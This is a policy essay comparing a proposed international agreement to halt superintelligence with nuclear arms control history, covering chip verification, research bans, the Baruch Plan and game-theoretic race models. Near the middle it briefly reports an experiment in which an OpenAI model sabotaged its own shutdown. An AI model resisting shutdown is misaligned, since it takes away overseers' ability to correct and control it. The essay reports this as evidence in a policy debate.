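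Letting states keep their chips makes the agreement easier to accept but also easier to abandon. The MIRI paper says that a state with chips might resume training before others could stop it, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry could take a decade or more. The drafters still prefer to keep the chips because they have other uses.

The research ban is rollback in the broader sense, since it would end existing programmes. The provisions closest to giving up finished weapons apply only when something has gone wrong. If inspectors cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. The council can require a state that breaks the rules to give up hardware. A state that withdraws must surrender or permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment during its year of notice. The drafters say they found no readily available precedent for such a strict exit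 clause. South Africa cooperated with inspectors when it no longer wanted the bomb, but it is hard to see why a government that no longer accepted the limits would cooperate in this way.

### Comparing chips with fissile material

The case for verification depends on comparing AI chips to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Both are scarce and hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to manufacture them. The IAEA already lets states without nuclear weapons keep nuclear material if it can check that they use it peacefully. It monitors more than 700 facilities using some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the drafters want similar supervision of data centres.

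In his 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker wrote that checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, but only with substantial preparation. Governments would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system they could expand quickly.

Inspectors can count chips one by one and check them against sales records, so chips don't pose the measurement problem that South Africa's uranium waste did. Finding hidden chips is harder. The MIRI team thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but it is unsure about 1,000 and expects difficulty below 100. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 16 would therefore need help from police, chip sellers and informants inside each country.

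A chip's past use is also hard to determine. Weapons-grade uranium is evidence in itself, but a chip looks the same after a banned training run as after a permitted one. INF inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a missile factory, and x-ray some of them, without going inside. Similar monitoring around a data centre would measure its power use, heat and network traffic, which give only clues about what the computers are calculating. The draft therefore allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and re-running some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Slower connections between chips could also help, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. The drafters hope that tamper-resistant devices in the chips will eventually allow remote checks, but estimate that good ones are two to five years away.

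A June 2026 report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would be good to be able to slow AI down, but drew a gloomier lesson from the INF Treaty. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the report's warning that verification systems like the treaty's took decades to build and that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The drafters point out that the largest data centres are hard to hide. Both claims can be right, because a satellite can find a data centre without showing what is running inside it.

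AI progress has also weakened one of the draft's assumptions. The drafters were willing to let companies run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By June 2026, Goldstein reports, AI was writing 80% of Anthropic's code. If companies can advance AI research with the models they already have, capping training is not enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor what those models are doing, which the drafters say would be more intrusive and might eventually be impossible.

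### Research that leaves no physical trace

Physics sets a minimum on the fissile material in a bomb. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that developers need. The MIRI paper cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A week-long run on 16 chips, which nobody would have to report, could then match what a run at the 10^24 cap achieves today. Some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, cut the required operations about sevenfold.

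The drafters propose restricting the research itself. They would ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specific applications would remain legal. Governments would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, and American and Chinese officials could interview them or place auditors in their organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

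The drafters cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a legal precedent. Under it, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop it from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The law is also a weak precedent for AI, because the American government controlled most of the knowledge it wanted to protect, whereas much of what researchers know about training AI is already public. That control did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb three years after the law passed.

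The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, may be a better precedent. AI researchers would also need a reason to cooperate with a ban that ended their careers.

Runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors might notice a new technique tried at that scale. They would have little chance of noticing a few researchers working on another kind of AI with ordinary computers, as the drafters more or less concede. A ban would probably still slow progress, since most researchers want legal jobs and many need large computers. But if it halved the rate of improvement, the hundredfold fall would still take only about eight years, which is enough for a short pause but not for the decades the drafters have in mind.

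### States that refuse to join or cheat

Yudkowsky and Soares take up the first problem in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website. Like Grace, they think no government that understood the danger would want superintelligence, so they expect such governments to join. They concede that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and a 5% chance of killing everyone might take the gamble. The draft treaty would impose sanctions on such a state and deny it chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, other states could sabotage or bomb its data centres.

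The drafters' precedents include UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. The record of this method is mixed, though Yudkowsky and Soares write that it "has worked before". North Korea built a bomb despite heavy pressure, and according to Petrovics, air strikes backfired in Iraq and Syria. Iran and Iraq were also much weaker than the states that attacked them and had no nuclear weapons. These cases provide very little evidence about how the United States and China could enforce an agreement on each other.

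Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat, and that American companies would mostly obey the rules while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese ones did not. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would check each other's facilities, so neither government would be relied on to police itself. But the MIRI version has a serious flaw, because every council member must agree to an inspection of a suspected secret site. Either China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the CWC, the stated model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The website's draft requires a majority of its 15-member council, which is closer to the CWC but probably harder for the United States and China to accept.

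### New START's expiry and the 2026 calls for restraint

New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Its expiration does not undo the earlier cuts or discredit the inspection methods that the drafters borrow. Kimball says each country still has fewer than 800 strategic launchers, under half the number START allowed. But he warns that both could now increase their arsenals for the first time in decades.

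The expiry is stronger evidence against the claim that such agreements last. The MIRI draft has no fixed end date, but neither did the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. When a nuclear treaty ends, expanding an arsenal usually takes years, which leaves some time to negotiate a replacement. An AI agreement could collapse much faster if its members had kept their chips.

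Some advocates have responded by demanding restraint on AI and nuclear weapons together. Five months after the expiry, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) called on nuclear states to resume negotiations, and on governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of AI possible through verification and other shared mechanisms. According to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), more than 200 people took part in the assembly, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The declaration offers no nuclear treaty as a model for AI. It mentions the NPT only in connection with nuclear disarmament, and describes the early nuclear age as a missed chance for humanity.

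Kimball, who spoke at the assembly, wants the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT to freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers before they negotiate cuts. Such a freeze resembles an AI pause more closely than START does, because it stops growth without first requiring reductions. But part of the freeze's appeal is that governments could verify it remotely, whereas an AI pause would need inspectors inside the data centres.

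## The argument that nuclear history is a warning

The superpowers signed the INF Treaty and START after decades of building nuclear weapons. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would have to come much earlier in the technology's history. Governments tried to reach an early agreement on atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied that failure for possible lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites them. Other writers have since drawn opposite lessons from the 1946 attempt.

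### How the Baruch Plan failed

In 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating international control. The most detailed American plan came only after Hiroshima. Consultants led by Oppenheimer finished it in March 1946 for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal.

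The Acheson–Lilienthal report assumed that inspection alone could not stop states from cheating, so it proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The authority would also do all the dangerous work itself, including research on weapons. States could run their own power stations, using fuel that the report wrongly said could be made useless for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold most of them if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a series of stages, but the report set no date for it to stop making new ones.

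President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch made it more hawkish. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block punishments for violations, which might include an atomic attack. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first, before the United States revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what it wanted and then withdraw, having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, similarly complained at the time that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium reserves and the state of their research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

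Baruch presented his plan in June 1946. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their existing ones within three months, which in practice meant the United States would disarm first. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Historians believe Moscow never expected Washington to accept. By then the Truman administration had also lost whatever hope it had of an agreement, and both governments kept talking for propaganda. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

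### Why a better offer would probably have failed too

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. One cause was the order of the stages. Only one side had bombs, so any order left at least one side exposed at some point, and the two governments disagreed about how much each step was worth.

Another cause was that inspection open enough to reassure one party would have endangered the other. To rule out a secret Soviet programme, inspectors would have needed to go almost anywhere in the country, and their findings could have guided an attack. The Soviets had reason to fear this, because between 1945 and 1949 several American generals favoured using force to stop them from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would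 have satisfied both governments.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take such risks. American officials relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and many expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, opposed foreign inspectors, and did not seem to fear an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

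Clearer thinking in Washington would therefore probably not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe list what they call "distant counterfactuals", the very different circumstances in which a deal might have been possible:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945.
- The two powers have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
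- Their leaders worry far more about an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by attack or coercion.

Equal strength is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. Neither the United States nor China has superintelligence, so neither would have to give it up first. But the two countries are still not equal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and conclude that slowing everyone down would help China.

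Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise readers to learn more from how officials behaved than from the result. Their argument depends heavily on their claim about Stalin, yet historians have written less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Because 1946 is one case, and one that involved Stalin, it does not prove that an AI treaty must fail.

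### Opposite lessons from the same failure

The hopeful lesson is that a proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe think this takes a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics, both of which existed in 1946. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, this time for AI. But it is much easier for a proposal to become one government's policy than an international agreement. Baruch and his team supported international control only as long as it required no substantial American compromise.

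Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) drew a less hopeful lesson in the RAND report *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*. According to Hatz, they conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will see any AI proposal the same way if it locks in one country's lead. This is good advice for treaty drafters, and MIRI's draft follows some of it by giving the United States and China the same cap. But if Zaidi and Dafoe are right about Stalin, a fair offer would also have failed.

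Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. That is a worse precedent for a pause than the Baruch Plan's failure, because if rivals agree on limits only after both have built the dangerous technology, an agreement on superintelligence would come too late.

Campaigners tend to treat the plan as a missed opportunity. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), an essay by the campaign group ControlAI, presents it as the alternative to decades of mutually assured destruction. ControlAI blames the plan's failure on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, which it calls "largely symbolic" in arms control, and recommends building trust first through measures such as outside audits of AI systems. But sovereignty was more than symbolic for the Soviet Union, which would have had to show its atomic plants to the only country with atomic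 bombs.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) retells the story as if it were about an AI pause, with scientists warning of an existential threat, the leading country offering to give up control and its main rival refusing. The blogger tentatively suggests that a limited enforcement agency may be more feasible than a single global monopoly. That fits what happened, since governments founded the much weaker IAEA in 1957. The blogger also writes that "a few small changes to history" could have avoided much of the danger, which is hard to reconcile with Zaidi and Dafoe's list.

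Hatz describes a separate warning that Toby Ord (2022) drew from Soviet espionage on the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even extreme secrecy would not keep rivals far behind in AI, so a leader would have little time left for safety work at the end. This weakens Shulman's case for keeping an American lead now in order to slow down later.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe themselves list most of the objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, but AI may cause no comparable harm before governments have to act. AI is already a major industry, and private companies lead it. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful.

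Recent critics build on these differences. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors can count. Advocates' general answer is that they claim less for precedent than critics suppose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites past treaties as evidence that governments can carry out such a plan, not that it will work.

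**No Hiroshima.** Grace doubts that people need a disaster to persuade them, noting that the typical AI researcher in a survey already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, expects political will to grow as evidence builds up and AI affects more people's lives. He argues this in a 2026 essay on restraining AI, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The timing of nuclear negotiations supports the sceptics, since serious talks came only after the bomb, despite Bohr's earlier warning.

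But a demonstration can also make rivals want the technology. Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project. Dodge and Hochberg describe an Anthropic model that in 2026 found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. They also describe an earlier experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown. They conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible.

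**Commercial value.** People in 1946 expected cheap electricity and new medicines from atomic energy, so the planners preferred international control to a ban, but they had no existing industry to lose. Aguirre answers that narrower AI tools could provide many of the benefits without the danger. Carlsmith likes the idea but suspects that the trade-offs will be harsher than Aguirre hopes. Of the advocates' replies, the appeal to narrower tools depends most on technology that nobody has yet shown to be good enough.

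**Private developers.** McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments tightly control nuclear weapons but have much less control over AI companies. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) add in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules. Carlsmith thinks that regulating companies within one country is the easier part of the problem, because governments already regulate aircraft and medicines. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs cites this case as an argument against a pause, because Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the flaw behind the order, which suggests that stopping one company may achieve little.

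Beyond some number, more nuclear weapons add little to a country's security, while more capable AI may keep adding to its power. This difference helps explain why the superpowers eventually accepted caps on their arsenals. It does less to explain why they failed to agree on controls in 1946, when neither had nearly enough weapons to feel secure. AI may also have a limit if, as Grace argues, a machine that destroys its owner is worthless. Nobody knows where that limit lies, so a government's choice depends on how likely it thinks disaster is and what it expects its rival to do.

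### Grace's games

Grace works through that choice with three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds more than the other takes 10 from the other player. In the second and third games, building by either player may also destroy everything, in which case each player loses 10. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the builder's first when only one player builds.

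| Chance of destruction | Neither builds | One builds | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | 0, 0 | 9, −10 | −1, −1 | Always build |
| 50% (safety-or-suicide race) | 0, 0 | −1, −10 | −6, −6 | Match the rival |
| 100% (suicide race) | 0, 0 | −11, −10 | −11, −11 | Never build |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. A promise to stop cannot hold by itself, because a player whose rival keeps the promise gains 9 by breaking it. At a 50% risk, a lone builder gives up 1 and then has equal chances of winning 10 and losing 10, so it expects to lose 1 and would do better to stop too. A mutual halt could therefore hold without punishment, as long as each side believed that the other had stopped.

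That belief has to be strong, because with Grace's numbers and a 50% risk, a player should hold back only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other is building. Inspection would still matter in this game, but mainly to reassure each side rather than to catch a government that wants to cheat.

The result also depends on the chance of destruction, *p*. A lone builder's expected payoff is 9 − 20*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 45%. In that range both sides build, so two governments that each saw a 40% chance of destroying everything would still race. Between 45% and 90%, each side should do what the other does, and above 90% neither should build.

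Grace stresses that her numbers are made up, and that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss from destruction is 100 instead of 10, matching becomes the best policy once the risk reaches about 8%. At a 50% risk, a player should then hold back unless it is more than 92% sure that the other is building. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because once a rival is building, a second builder adds nothing to the danger in this game.

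Grace gets yet another result from a more elaborate model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety. She finds that the best response is still to put all effort into safety, even though this gives up any chance of finishing first. She says these models probably aren't very good but are better than the intuitions behind racing.

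### What Carlsmith adds

Carlsmith compares AI to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will settle for a hare if they expect the other to desert. Suppose a country sees a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country has good reason to rush too, since winning lowers the risk and gives it more say over the future. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Both racing and restraint are then stable, and a government can cause a race by assuming that its rival will rush.

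Carlsmith also drops Grace's assumption that a second builder adds no danger. If two separate projects can each go wrong, joining the race raises the total risk, and holding back may be better even when the rival rushes.

Carlsmith is less hopeful about how an agreement would work. Researchers would need a way to get approval for the next system once they could show it was safe. An international body could not judge this without seeing how the system worked, and governments would assume that its staff were passing the details to their rivals. This resembles the inspection problem of 1946. Carlsmith thinks a determined coalition could still hold AI back for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He worries that combining AI development in one international project would concentrate too much power, as the Atomic Development Authority might have done.

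Carlsmith also points out that a player may not believe in the risk, and would then rush whatever the others do and might not even want an agreement. In Grace's game, a government that puts the danger at 10% will always build. A rival that puts it at 50% and knows this should build too, so one sceptical government is enough to start the race. The US government has sounded sceptical at times. Dodge and Hochberg quote Vice President J.D. Vance telling an international summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Better inspections would not change the mind of a government that thinks the danger is small.
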